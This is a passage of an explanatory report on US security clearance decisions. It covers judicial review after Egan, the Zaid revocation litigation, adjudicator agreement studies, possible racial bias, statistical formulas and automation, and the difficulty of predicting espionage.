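An applicant who loses before the Appeal Board usually can't ask a court to reconsider whether she is trustworthy. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The Navy had denied a civilian employee a clearance and then removed him from a job that required one. He challenged his removal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, and the Court had to decide whether that board could also review the clearance denial.

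The Court held that it could not unless Congress had clearly authorized it. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* summarizes the reasoning. A clearance decision predicts whether someone might compromise secrets. The Court thought such predictions require national security expertise and belong to the executive agency responsible for the information.

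Lower courts have since had to decide which disputes *Egan* covers. They usually ask whether ruling on a claim would require them to second-guess a security judgment.

| Case | What the employee alleged | Did the court review it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mowery* (Fourth Circuit, 2022) | The CIA stopped processing him for an assignment because of his religion | No | The CIA had judged his trustworthiness, even though it did not call this a clearance decision |
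| *Johnson v. Raytheon* (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | His employer monitored him, reported him to the Navy and fired him for raising concerns | No | The court would have had to question the Navy's findings that he broke security rules |
| *Gonzales v. Battelle* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | His employer withdrew a guard's fitness certificate because of a disability | Yes | The certificate concerned his medical and physical ability to do the job |
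| *Shiba v. Mullin* (Seventh Circuit, 2026) | An agency stalled his clearance in retaliation for earlier complaints | No | The court would have had to examine the agency's reasons for withholding the clearance |

A single lawsuit can include both claims that courts can review and claims that they can't. In *Johnson*, the court considered the plaintiff's claim that a colleague had told him not to report his concerns to the Navy, because this involved no security judgment, but it rejected the claim on other grounds. One judge dissented from applying *Egan* to a private employer at all, arguing that the doctrine should not protect a contractor accused of firing a whistleblower.

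Courts also disagree about whether the rule limits their jurisdiction. In *Mowery*, the court held that it had no jurisdiction. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported that the judges in *Shiba* called the rule a "nonjurisdictional limit". They thought that a court can hear the case but must accept the agency's judgment, so Shiba still lost.

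Under SEAD 4, agencies may not discriminate by race, religion or sex in clearance decisions. After *Egan*, an applicant who suspects discrimination may have nowhere to prove it outside the executive branch, because a court would have to examine the agency's real reasons. SEAD 4 also creates no right enforceable in court. The ban therefore depends heavily on agencies policing themselves.

Courts are more willing to make agencies follow their own procedures. The *Mowery* court noted that it might be able to do this, although Mowery had not identified a specific violation. In July 2026 the same court ruled for intelligence officers whom the government wanted to fire over temporary assignments to diversity programs. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the court accepted that agency directors have broad discretion to dismiss people but held that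 the officers were entitled to the reassignment and appeal rights in the agencies' regulations. The case concerned employment, not clearances, and Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government has asked the full court to review it.

### Clearances revoked by presidential order

The rules have always allowed the government to deny a contractor a clearance without a hearing in exceptional cases. The head of a department must personally make this decision, after determining that the normal procedures would endanger national security. Nobody can challenge that determination within the system.

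In March 2025 President Trump bypassed even this procedure. He ordered every agency head to revoke any active clearances held by certain named people. They included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to the ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The order also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and others in national security cases.

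Zaid sued in May 2025, calling the order political retribution. In December, District Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from applying it to him, as PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reported. The injunction did not protect the 14 other people named in the order. The Justice Department said in January that it would restore Zaid's clearance while it appealed, but it did not rule out agencies revoking it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*.

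Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 14 May 2026. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that *Egan* and later cases protect decisions that agencies reach through a process. He told the judges that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, and that nobody had assessed him individually, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. Zaid also claims violations of the constitutional rights to free speech, due process and counsel.

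The government argues that the President has the final say over access to classified information and that courts have no authority to review his decisions. It took the same position in a linked appeal about orders against four law firms. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review this. He named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he took the same view of revoking a clearance because of a person's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

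Lowell has the stronger argument about expertise. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy partly because predicting who will compromise secrets takes experience, and courts have little reason to defer on that ground when nobody made a prediction. But the Court also relied on the executive's authority over classified information, which does not depend on how carefully the President uses it. If the judges give more weight to authority than to expertise, the government could win even though nobody assessed Zaid.

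The court appears not to have ruled by December 2026. On 19 November Paul Clement, who represents the law firms, was still discussing how the Supreme Court might become involved in their case (Simson, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, 2026). Other disputes may follow. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said in August that he would sue to get his clearance back (Newsday, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

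If the government wins, the thirteen guidelines, the Statement of Reasons and the hearing will still bind adjudicators, but they will protect a clearance holder only as long as the President chooses not to intervene.

### Access before an investigation

Presidents can also grant access outside the ordinary process. In January 2025 Trump authorized interim access to Top Secret and SCI material for up to six months, so that new officials could start work before investigators had finished. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a commentary by a former intelligence executive in Homeland Security Newswire, explains that an administration might want this because the ordinary process is slow. In early 2025 an initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 206 days, excluding the slowest 10% of cases, while the goal was 114.

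The cost formula can support interim access. Leaving a senior White House post empty for seven months is harmful, so D is large and the acceptable risk rises. But the government is then relying on the average risk of people in similar positions, because it has not yet learned much about this person. The argument weakens as the months pass, since an investigation costs little compared with the damage a bad appointment could do.

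The commentary describes the case of Natalie Harp, one of Trump's closest aides, who worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process, according to the news channel MS NOW. She may have started with interim access. She reportedly declined several times to begin the process and submitted her forms only after colleagues raised concerns and Trump intervened. She has since received a clearance.

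The engineer would normally be denied a clearance for refusing to complete the questionnaire. SEAD 4 does not apply to the President's staff unless he directs otherwise, so Harp may not have broken its rules. Contractor employees with interim clearances have much less protection, because Directive 5220.6 gives them no right to a Statement of Reasons or a hearing if officials withdraw the clearance during the investigation.

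## How far adjudicators agree, and how judgment compares with formulas

Because SEAD 4 leaves so much to judgment, an applicant's result could depend on who reads her file. Officials have worried about this since at least 1985, when the Stilwell Commission, a Defense Department inquiry into the department's own security, warned that it was "possible to reach different adjudicative determinations in applying the same guidelines" to the same findings. For *Personnel Security Adjudicators*, Ziemak and Laurence (1987) interviewed 18 Army, Navy and Air Force adjudicators about how they worked. Those who could describe their method said they read the whole file and looked for patterns of behavior. Junior adjudicators said they got too little feedback.

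Agreement is easier to study than accuracy, because researchers only have to give several adjudicators the same file, rather than wait to see who betrays a secret. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, but if two adjudicators decide the same case differently, one of them must be wrong.

### The 1999 workshop

PERSEREC ran an experiment of this kind in July 1999. Carney and Marshall-Mies, whose survey of adjudicators came from the same project, brought 14 senior adjudicators and one administrative judge to Alexandria, Virginia, for four days. The participants had an average of 12 years' experience. The researchers had asked the Defense Department's adjudication offices for difficult cases in which approval and denial seemed equally likely, and received 80. With help from a retired adjudicator, they chose 13, one for each guideline, and removed identifying details. Each participant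 then read the cases independently and recommended granting or denying eligibility.

The table shows the results. The fourth column, which is not in the original, gives the chance that two participants picked at random would have agreed.

| Main guideline (second guideline) | Majority | Share in the majority | Chance that two participants agree | Official decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance (foreign preference) | Deny | 100% | 100% | Pending |
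| Computer misuse (security violations) | Deny | 100% | 100% | Unknown |
| Mental disorders (drugs) | Deny | 93% | 86% | Deny |
| Sexual behavior (crime) | Deny | 92% | 85% | Deny |
| Drugs (personal conduct) | Deny | 92% | 85% | Deny |
| Foreign preference (foreign influence) | Deny | 87% | 75% | Grant |
| Mental disorders (sexual behavior) | Deny | 86% | 74% | Grant |
| Outside activities (foreign influence) | Grant | 86% | 74% | Withdrawn |
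| Crime (alcohol) | Grant | 79% | 64% | Grant |
| Finances (personal conduct) | Deny | 67% | 52% | Deny |
| Security violations (personal conduct) | Deny | 64% | 51% | Deny |
| Foreign influence (outside activities) | Grant | 57% | 47% | Pending |
| Alcohol (crime) | Even split | 50% | 46% | Grant |

On average, 81 percent of participants sided with the majority. Carney and Marshall-Mies concluded that senior adjudicators may be highly consistent when they decide identical cases. This conclusion has some support, since they had picked cases likely to cause disagreement. But 81 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible answers the share in the majority is always at least half. The participants also denied most of the cases, so they would often have agreed by chance.

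### Correcting for chance

Fleiss' kappa is a standard measure of agreement among several people that corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Carney and Marshall-Mies did not publish a kappa, but their percentages allow an estimate in three steps.

1. **Find how often two participants agreed.** About 14 people decided each case. In the case about security violations, 64 percent means that 9 of 14 voted to deny and 5 to grant. Fourteen people form 91 pairs. The nine who voted to deny form 36 agreeing pairs and the other five form 10, so 46 of the 91 pairs agreed, or 51 percent. The average over all 13 cases is about 72 percent.
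2. **Find how often they would have agreed by chance.** Participants voted to deny about 70 percent of the time. Two people who voted at random at that rate would both deny in 49 percent of cases and both grant in 9 percent, so they would agree in about 58 percent.
3. **Compare the two.** Without rounding the percentages first:

kappa = (0.721 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.34

The participants therefore achieved about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 counts as "fair" by a common rule of thumb. The estimate comes from only 13 cases, and a different 13 could easily have given 0.2 or 0.5.

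Adjudicators would agree far more often on ordinary cases, but that alone wouldn't show that they judge well. Officials approve about 98 percent of applicants, so two adjudicators who each refused 2 percent at random would still agree in 96 percent of cases, even though they would almost never refuse the same person. Agreement on difficult cases is therefore more informative than agreement across all cases.

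Elsewhere, Carney and Marshall-Mies give a higher figure, saying that 157 of 179 individual decisions, or 88 percent, matched the majority. But the percentages in their own table imply about 144 matches and 35 dissents, not 157 and 22. The two closest cases account for about 13 dissents, so the researchers may have left those dissents out. They also report the 88 percent as a coefficient of internal consistency of 0.88, but this appears to be the same raw percentage, with no correction for chance.

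Disagreement also limits how accurate the participants can have been. The average participant was wrong in about 19 percent of cases if the majority was always right, and in more if the majority was sometimes wrong.

### Why the participants disagreed

The participants also rated the main guideline easier to apply in the four cases with the least agreement than in the other nine. So an adjudicator who finds a case straightforward can't assume that her colleagues would decide it the same way.

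The group's discussion of those four cases showed that in one, a medical expert's opinion conflicted with other evidence. In the other three, the people involved had given conflicting accounts. Carney and Marshall-Mies blamed the facts of these cases rather than the guidelines. This only partly defends the guidelines, because conflicting evidence is a large part of what makes a case difficult, and the guidelines give adjudicators little help in deciding whom to believe.

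The disagreement came from nearly all the participants. The researchers counted one person who always sided with the majority, twelve who dissented once or twice, one who dissented three times, and one who dissented four times. An agency therefore couldn't have solved the problem by retraining one unusually strict or lenient adjudicator.

The participants agreed even less with the official decisions. In the nine cases that had an official decision, an average of 62 percent of participants reached the same result. Random votes at the same rates of denial would have matched about 52 percent of the time. Two cases account for much of the disagreement. In one, the applicant had expressed a preference for a foreign country but didn't have dual citizenship or meet any other condition listed in the guidelines on foreign ties. In the other, the applicant had had a temporary mental condition and had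 engaged in legal sexual behavior that didn't expose them to pressure. Large majorities of participants would have denied each applicant, but the agencies had approved both. Without these two cases, agreement would have averaged about 77 percent.

The agencies may have known something that the researchers removed to protect the applicants' identities. If not, the result is worrying, because it would mean that experienced adjudicators can be nearly unanimous and still disagree with the colleagues who handled the real case.

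Having several people decide each case would help only a little. If three randomly chosen participants had voted on each file, their joint decision would have matched the majority of the full group about 86 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for one person. Voting can correct for one person's odd reading of a file, but it can't resolve disagreement across the profession about how a case should be decided.

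Carney and Marshall-Mies recommended a systematic study of consistency within and between the adjudication offices, the judges and the appeal boards. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out. PERSEREC's list of its achievements through 2014 doesn't include one, so the 1999 workshop may still be the only public experiment of its kind. PERSEREC has since developed a certification program for Defense Department adjudicators, which began in 2010 and became mandatory in 2012 for those who sign decisions. It requires training, experience on the job and an examination. The program may well have made decisions more consistent, and repeating the workshop would be the obvious way to find out.

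### Judges and appeal boards

Nearly all the workshop participants were adjudicators. Officials with different jobs may disagree more, and a larger set of real cases provides some evidence that they do. In the late 1990s, soldiers and civilian employees who had lost their clearances could appear before a DOHA judge. The judge sent a written recommendation to an appeal board in the person's own agency, and the board made the final decision. Crawford and colleagues compared the recommendations with the final decisions in 742 such cases.

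| | Board approved | Board denied |
|---|---|---|
| Judge recommended approval | 151 | 120 |
| Judge recommended denial | 32 | 439 |

The judge and the board agreed in 590 cases, or about 80 percent. Chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement, so kappa was about 0.53. This is higher than in the workshop, but the boards had the judge's recommendation, reasons and hearing transcript, so some of the agreement probably came from boards following the judge. Boards could also consider new information, so some of the disagreement may have been justified.

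When boards disagreed with judges, it was mostly to deny people the judges would have approved. Judges would have denied 63 percent of these people, and boards denied 75 percent. Boards rejected 44 percent of the recommendations to approve but only 7 percent of those to deny. The boards were consistently stricter than the judges, whereas disagreement in the workshop looked like noise, with different people dissenting in different cases.

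It's hard to say which group was right. Both were applying the same standard for approval, so the standard can't be used to decide between them. The judges had met the person and heard the testimony, which may have made them better informed or simply more sympathetic. Each board had three voting members, two of whom worked outside security. The boards' agency would bear the consequences of a bad approval, which may have made the members cautious.

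### Facts that adjudicators did not record

Adjudicators can also disagree about which facts in a file raise a concern, before they weigh those facts. For GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), analysts who had taken Defense Department training for adjudicators reviewed a random sample of 404 Top Secret files, representing about 3,800 cases that six offices had decided in May 2000. The analysts listed the significant adverse facts they found and compared their lists with the adjudicators' records.

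The analysts agreed with the adjudicators in 60 percent of cases. In 33 percent, they found at least one significant adverse fact that the adjudicator hadn't recorded. In the other 7 percent, the adjudicator had recorded a concern that the analysts didn't think was there. Adjudicators most often left out financial problems (12 percent of all cases), followed by personal conduct and foreign influence (10 percent each). One civilian employee had gone bankrupt in 1992 and owed $98,000 on credit cards, but the adjudicator had recorded none of his financial problems.

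GAO also estimated that 16 percent of case files contained adverse facts and nothing to mitigate them, though nearly everyone in the sample had received approval.

Adjudicators may have considered facts they did not record. Officials explained that experienced adjudicators sometimes decided cases "in their heads" and wrote nothing down if they considered a concern mitigated. The analysts could also be wrong. In one file, a person had gone bankrupt, had wages garnished three times and was late on one current bill. The adjudicator had written that bankruptcy is a legal way to deal with debts, that the garnishments had paid off what was owed, and that the current bill was only 30 days late. GAO thought this insufficient, but the adjudicator had seen all the facts and weighed them differently.

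The rate of omission also varied by office. Air Force adjudicators left out concerns about foreign influence in 15 percent of cases and Army adjudicators in 2 percent. Each office's figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so part of this difference may be due to chance. But the offices also differed in practice, as most adjudicators in five of them recorded a drunk-driving conviction as a concern about both alcohol and crime, while most in the sixth recorded only alcohol. PERSEREC's handbook defined some of the vague terms, but the department didn't require adjudicators to use it because officials feared they would treat it as a checklist. Almost half of the adjudicators had taken no courses at the department's security academy since 1995.

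The Defense Department accepted the recommendations but was slow to act on them. GAO eventually closed two of the four recommendations, those on common training and common quality checks, as not implemented. A later GAO review found documentation problems in 47 of 50 adjudicators' reports.

The investigations that adjudicators relied on also had gaps. GAO's *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2009) examined 100 first-time Top Secret clearances from July 2008 and estimated that 87 percent of the investigators' reports lacked required documents, most often proof of employment. In 22 percent of their files, adjudicators had not adequately recorded why someone with a security concern had received a clearance. The department had no formal guidance on when an adjudicator could decide a case with an incomplete report. One adjudicator might send a report back for more work while another approved the applicant,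 even if both would have judged a complete file the same way.

Without a record of the reasons for a decision, a supervisor can't tell whether it was sound or careless, and researchers can't learn how adjudicators weigh the evidence. The decision may still be right even if a document is missing. In 2009, PERSEREC built tools to monitor the quality of investigations and adjudication records. These tools can show whether an adjudicator recorded her reasons, but not whether another adjudicator would have reached the same result.

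### Possible bias

Adjudicators could agree perfectly and still be biased if they all share the same prejudice. In *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, RAND researchers Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues tried to find out whether Black applicants face unfair obstacles. They could not measure this because the government doesn't collect data on race at any point in the process, so nobody can say whether it refuses Black applicants more often than white ones.

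The researchers instead looked for places where bias could enter. Investigators meet applicants in person, and adjudicators can often guess someone's race from a name, a hometown or membership in an organization. They may be more willing to believe an excuse from someone like themselves, or assume that an applicant fits a stereotype.

Bias could also enter through the facts adjudicators consider. About 46 percent of the reasons for denial in contractor cases in 2019 were financial. Black college graduates owed an average of $7,400 more in student debt than white graduates, and the gap grew to about $25,000 within a few years. An adjudicator who treated every applicant's debts the same way would therefore still raise more concerns about Black applicants. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how well debt predicts a risk to secrets.

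Piquado and colleagues also searched an online forum about clearances and found 82 relevant discussions, 49 of which used words such as "unfair" or "bias". Only five mentioned race, and all the posts were anonymous, so this is very weak evidence about how agencies treat Black applicants.

The researchers recommended that the government start collecting data on race. The data would reveal any racial gap in approval rates, but the gap could have several causes. An experiment like the 1999 workshop could separate them better by giving adjudicators files that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race. Any difference in approval rates would then come from the adjudicators' judgment.

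### Would a formula do better?

A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, so it would remove the disagreement seen in the workshop. It is harder to tell whether its answers would be more accurate. Psychologists have studied this since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which distinguished collecting information from combining it. People may have to collect the facts, for example by interviewing an applicant, but either an expert or a fixed rule can then combine them.

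Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical rules predicted the same things, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would offend again. The rules did at least as well as the experts in almost every study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Rules kept their advantage over experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview information.

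That last result is troubling because the clearance process relies heavily on interviews. It doesn't mean that agencies should stop interviewing applicants, since an interview can uncover a debt or an arrest that a rule could then take into account. The problem may be that experts give too much weight to the impression a person makes.

Meehl also described the best case for human judgment. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but he breaks his leg on Thursday, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Defenders of the whole-person concept can argue that clearance files are full of such unusual facts, and some files do contain them, like that of the man with two autistic children. But experts who may override a formula tend to do so too often, because many facts that seem special turn out not to matter. They also need feedback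 to learn which facts do matter, and adjudicators seldom get any because they almost never find out what a refused applicant would have done.

The same lack of feedback makes it hard to build a formula. Statisticians normally set a formula's weights by checking which facts were associated with the outcome in past cases. Few people betray secrets, and some who do are never caught, so there is too little data to set the weights this way.

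Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, offered a partial solution by showing that a rule can work well even if every fact has the same weight. The designer chooses facts that seem relevant, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. The designer needs no outcome data to set the weights.

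In one of Dawes's examples, student judges at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that weighted the ten facts equally reached 0.60. Dawes also tested formulas that imitated each judge, with weights derived from that judge's predictions. These reached 0.50, better than the judges themselves, apparently because they applied each judge's weights consistently.

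Agencies could build either kind of rule for clearances today. An equal-weight rule could give one point for each of ten facts, such as an unpaid debt, a recent arrest or a false answer on the questionnaire. Agencies could use past decisions to build a rule that imitates adjudicators, but only if the files recorded the relevant facts, and the files GAO examined often didn't.

There are several objections to such a rule:

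- **Relevance.** Dawes's rules worked because the facts really did predict grades, which he could check afterwards. If unpaid debts have little to do with betrayal, an equal-weight rule will be consistently wrong about people with debts.
- **The cutoff.** Points rank applicants by concern but don't give the probability that someone will do harm. Officials would still have to decide how many points are too many.
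- **Double counting.** Adding up points treats related problems as if they were independent.
- **Evasion.** A foreign intelligence service that knew the scoring could choose recruits with low scores. It can already do this to some extent, because SEAD 4 is public, but an exact cutoff would make it easier.
- **Inherited bias.** A rule that imitates adjudicators would copy any prejudice they share, and a rule that counts debts would reproduce racial differences in debt.

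Most of these objections also apply to adjudicators, who rely on facts of uncertain relevance, have no agreed cutoff and may count the same event twice. Evasion is the strongest objection to formulas in particular, because Meehl's and Grove's studies mostly didn't involve adversaries trying to beat the test. On balance, the research gives good reason to expect a simple rule to be more consistent than adjudicators, and some reason to expect it to be at least as accurate. It doesn't justify letting a rule refuse people on its own, since nobody has tested one against the outcome that matters.

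### Structured judgment

Clinicians who assess the risk of violence often use a method between free judgment and a formula. A widely used example is the HCR-20, a list of 20 risk factors. Ten concern the person's history, five the person's current mental state and attitudes, and five the circumstances the person is likely to face. The clinician must rate every factor, then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high without having to add up the ratings.

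SEAD 4 works in a similar way but is looser, because an adjudicator doesn't have to rate each of the nine whole-person factors. Researchers have also followed up people whom clinicians assessed with the HCR-20 to see who became violent.

Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart did this for *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (2003), studying 100 patients released into the community after courts had found them not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. Agreement between raters' overall judgments was 0.61 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. This is well above the 0.34 from the clearance workshop, but the comparison favors the HCR-20 because nobody had picked these patients for being hard to judge. The overall judgments predicted violence, and they improved on the total of the 20 ratings alone.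 This is an exception to the usual finding that adding up the facts does at least as well as an expert.

Such tools are still only moderately accurate. *A Comparative Study of Violence Risk Assessment Tools* (Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel, 2011) reports a typical score of about 0.70 for the HCR-20, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one person later became violent and another didn't, a tool with that score would rank the violent one as riskier about 70 percent of the time. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of several tools, covering 24,827 people. Of those whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, about 41 percent went on to be violent.

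Agencies could borrow the method without any data on betrayal. They could require adjudicators to rate every factor in writing before making an overall decision, and have a second person independently rate a sample of files. Comparing the two sets of ratings would let agencies measure agreement regularly and see which factors raters disagree on most. The method might also make decisions more consistent, although the HCR-20 results come from a different field and don't guarantee it.

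### Automation

The government already lets software decide the easiest cases. PERSEREC developed eAdjudication, which checks the results of a Secret-level investigation for adverse information. If it finds none, it approves the applicant without a human adjudicator. PERSEREC based the system's rules on national policy and the practice of expert adjudicators. When eAdjudication began operating in 2009, it approved about 30 percent of Secret-level clearances in the Defense Department organizations that used it.

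This system is a formula in Meehl's sense, but a very cautious one. It doesn't need to weigh an arrest against a good work record, because any significant concern takes the case out of the clean group. It mainly saves time and money. Adjudicators would presumably have approved nearly all these people anyway, so the system does little to reduce disagreement in difficult cases. It also leaves human adjudicators with harder cases on average, so they may agree less often even if their judgment stays the same.

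The main risk is that the system approves someone whose file only looks clean. PERSEREC describes the system's detection of adverse information as reliable but gives no error rate in its account of the project. The system also depends entirely on the investigation, so it can't find an arrest that investigators missed. A human reader might notice a gap in the investigation, unless she was rushing through many apparently clean cases.

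DCSA is now going further by having AI make small decisions that then go to a human, according to the official DiMolfetta quoted in June 2026. A person still makes the final choice, but the small decisions can shape what that person sees. If the software wrongly decides that an arrest record belongs to somebody else, the adjudicator may never learn of it. Mistakes also add up. If a file requires 20 small decisions and the software gets each one right 99 percent of the time, about 18 percent of files will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

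Piquado and colleagues warned that software used in vetting could treat some groups as riskier because of unjustified assumptions in how it learned. Unlike one prejudiced adjudicator, a single program could apply the same assumption to every applicant. It would also be easier to test than an adjudicator, because researchers can run the same file through it repeatedly, changing one detail each time.

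DCSA could check its AI much as PERSEREC checked adjudicators in 1999. It could have one group of adjudicators decide a set of difficult files with the software's help and another group decide the same files without it, then publish how often the two groups agreed. If they reached different decisions, DCSA could trace which of the small decisions had caused the difference.

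## Whether clearance decisions predict betrayal

Clearance decisions are valid only if the people an agency refuses would have been more likely to do harm than the people it approves. Agreement among adjudicators doesn't show this, because they would also agree perfectly if they all followed a useless rule, such as refusing every applicant with red hair. Dawes could check his formulas against students' real grades, but researchers who study clearances have very little to compare the decisions with.

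### What researchers can observe

A clearance decision has four possible outcomes, and most of them leave no clear evidence.

| | Person would betray secrets | Person would keep them |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency approves** | Visible only if someone catches the spy | Looks the same as a spy nobody has caught |
| **Agency refuses** | Never visible | Never visible |

The bottom row is an example of what statisticians call the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the result. If an agency refuses the engineer from the earlier example because of her debts, it will never find out whether she would have sold anything. Because a wrong approval may end in a public trial while wrong denials go undetected, officials who learn only from the mistakes they see will tend to become stricter, whether or not they should.

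The number of spies discovered among the people an agency approved doesn't show how many future spies it refused. Suppose two agencies each discover 20 spies among the people they approved. One had 100 future spies among its applicants and refused 80 of them, while the other had 20 and refused none. Their records are the same, even though the first agency's process is far better.

Even for people who were approved, the evidence is incomplete. PERSEREC's database of Americans who spied against their country draws largely on public sources. According to Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002), it omits spies whose cases are still classified, many of those whom the government chose not to prosecute, and those nobody has found. A 1999 GAO audit reported that Defense Department officials had detected hundreds of other possible instances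 of espionage that did not end in a conviction. Some suspects had defected or killed themselves.

### Looking for a rare event

Betrayal is so rare that even a very accurate process would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. Suppose a million people apply for clearances, 100 of them would become spies, and the process catches 80 percent of the future spies but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 80 future spies and 99,990 other people. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

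| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future spies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 899,910 | 999,900 |
| Total | 100,070 | 899,930 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 1,250 of the flagged applicants is a future spy. The process is still useful because it lowers the risk among the people it approves from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 45,000, but it does so by refusing almost 100,000 harmless people. If a wrong approval does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong denial, denial is justified only when an applicant's risk is above about 0.1 percent, and the flagged group's risk is 0.08 percent.

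In practice, agencies refuse about 2 percent of applicants or fewer. If a process wrongly flagged only 2 percent of harmless applicants and caught 80 of the 100 spies, it would flag about 250 harmless people for each spy it caught. For half of the flagged applicants to be spies, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless person in 12,500, a far lower error rate than any test of character achieves.

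The assumed rate of 100 spies in a million people may also be too high. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than 10 in a million people (0.001 percent) with access to classified information ever commit treason. At 10 in a million, only about 1 in 12,500 flagged people would be a future spy.

Because spying is rare, it is also hard to discover which facts predict it. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, an article in a CIA journal, Wilder (2017) notes that there were only 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985 combined, even though those were exceptional years for such arrests. She concludes that too few spies have been arrested for a meaningful statistical prediction of who will become one.

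### The spies on record

GAO counted 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and September 1999. All had been through a background investigation and held clearances, 19 of them at a level that gave access to Top Secret information. This count is weak evidence that the process fails, because most people with access to secrets have clearances, so most people who betray secrets will too. It also leaves out would-be spies whom the process refused.

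It does allow a rough estimate of how often the government catches a spy. Sixty-eight of the 80 worked for the Defense Department, which had 4.3 million cleared people in 1985 and 2.4 million in 1998. That is about one or two convictions a year for every million clearance holders. Over a twenty-year career, there would be about 20 to 30 convictions per million, so the 100 spies in the example allow for several undiscovered spies for each convicted one.

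PERSEREC has reported on its database four times. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people, and a 2002 report covered 150. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209. The 2017 report also covers leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage.

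Herbig and Wiskoff report that very few of these people sought access in order to spy. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, likewise argues that spies who hide their intentions when hired are less common than those who turn later. Nearly half of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2007 were 40 or older at the time. An adjudicator reviewing a loyal 25-year-old can't detect a plan that doesn't exist yet, so she would have to predict how he will react to a divorce or a missed promotion fifteen years later.

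Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six spies who went through vetting after they had started spying. One of them, James Clark, had been part of a spy ring for ten years when he applied for a clearance as a contractor in 1986. He lied on the form about his twenty years in radical and Communist groups and received a Secret clearance, which the Army reaffirmed in 1992. His answers hid facts that would have raised concerns about allegiance and personal conduct, now Guidelines A and E.

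Spies' motives are less clear than the percentages suggest. In her 2008 report, Herbig found that among people who began spying after 1990 and had a single motive, 57 percent (about eight people) acted from divided loyalties and 7 percent (one person) acted for money. In 2017, she included more cases and more kinds of offense, and counted motives differently. For the same period, money was now the most common motive, at 28 percent, followed by divided loyalties, at 22 percent. Anyone who had redesigned the guidelines around the 2008 figures would have had to reconsider after the 2017 figures.

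### Signs that spies had in common

About 80 percent of the spies in the 2002 report had shown at least one behavior or condition that the guidelines treat as a concern. This is the best evidence that the guidelines' concerns are related to betrayal. But Herbig and Wiskoff warn that these signs "cannot by themselves predict espionage", because so many loyal clearance holders have them too.

Debt, for example, was one cause of the espionage for 63 of the 173 people in the 2008 report, or 36 percent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of all clearance holders have debts as serious as theirs. Among the million people in the earlier example, 100,000 would have serious debts, including 36 of the 100 spies. People with serious debts would be 3.6 times as likely as average to spy, but only about 1 in 2,800 of them would do so.

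Researchers seldom know how common a warning sign is among people who don't spy. Fischer, in *Espionage by the Numbers*, reports that 39 percent of arrested spies had foreign relatives, a share she describes as substantially higher than among cleared people in general. This gives some support to the concern in Guideline B, but in most of those cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

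The signs also change over time. Herbig's 2008 report gives these figures for people grouped by when they began spying:

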